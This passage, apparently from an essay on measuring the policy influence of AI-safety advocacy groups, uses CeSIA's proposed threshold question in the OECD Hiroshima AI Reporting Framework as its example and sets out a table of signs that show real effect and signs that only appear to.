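If an official who handled the drafts confirmed that nobody else had suggested a threshold question and that the OECD had not planned one, the claim would become very likely. If I put the chance of hearing this at 50% when the claim is true and 5% when it is false, the odds after the email rise to 7.5 to 1, a probability of 88%. A draft that contained the question before CeSIA proposed it would refute the claim. Charbel told the sceptical commenter that CeSIA's Hiroshima amendments are, or soon will be, publicly checkable. Anyone can check the final text, but checking who caused it requires the drafts.

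### Signs of real and imagined effect

Most organisations can't do this for every memo, so they rely on counts. CeSIA, for example, counts citations of its recommendations in official documents that will change policy. This is better than counting meetings, but as Gabriel Alfour of ControlAI has objected, it favours language that was already acceptable.

| Sign | How it can mislead | What to check |
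|---|---|---|
| Meetings held | Officials meet many people and act on little of what they hear | Whether the official did anything afterwards |
| Signatures | Signing may cost nothing and commit the signer to nothing | A vote or a question months later |
| Text adopted | Someone else may have supplied it, or nobody may follow it | Earlier drafts, then compliance |
| Budget | The money may come from another safety programme, or go unspent | Net spending after a year |
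| Staff | Posts may stay empty, or managers may give the new staff other work | Who is in post and what they produce |
| Behaviour changed | It may have been about to change anyway | Similar companies that the rule doesn't cover |

Counting only meetings and signatures gives false comfort. The other four are better signs of a real effect, and changed behaviour is the best because the others are meant to lead to it.

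The threshold question is now in adopted text. The OECD checks that a company has answered every question but will "not assess or verify the substance", according to its *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*. A company could therefore describe a threshold that it ignores in practice, although the OECD can remove the company from the list if someone shows that it acted differently from its report.

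The next round of reports will give some evidence on behaviour. The OECD plans to analyse those that arrived by 1 September 2026. Amazon, Cohere, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI pledged to use the new form, but they had already promised in Seoul to set thresholds, so their answers will be weak evidence of the question's effect. Answers from the 45 or so other organisations that pledged will be more useful. If several of them describe a threshold they had never published, a researcher could ask when they adopted it, whether the form was the reason, and whether the threshold has ever delayed a release.
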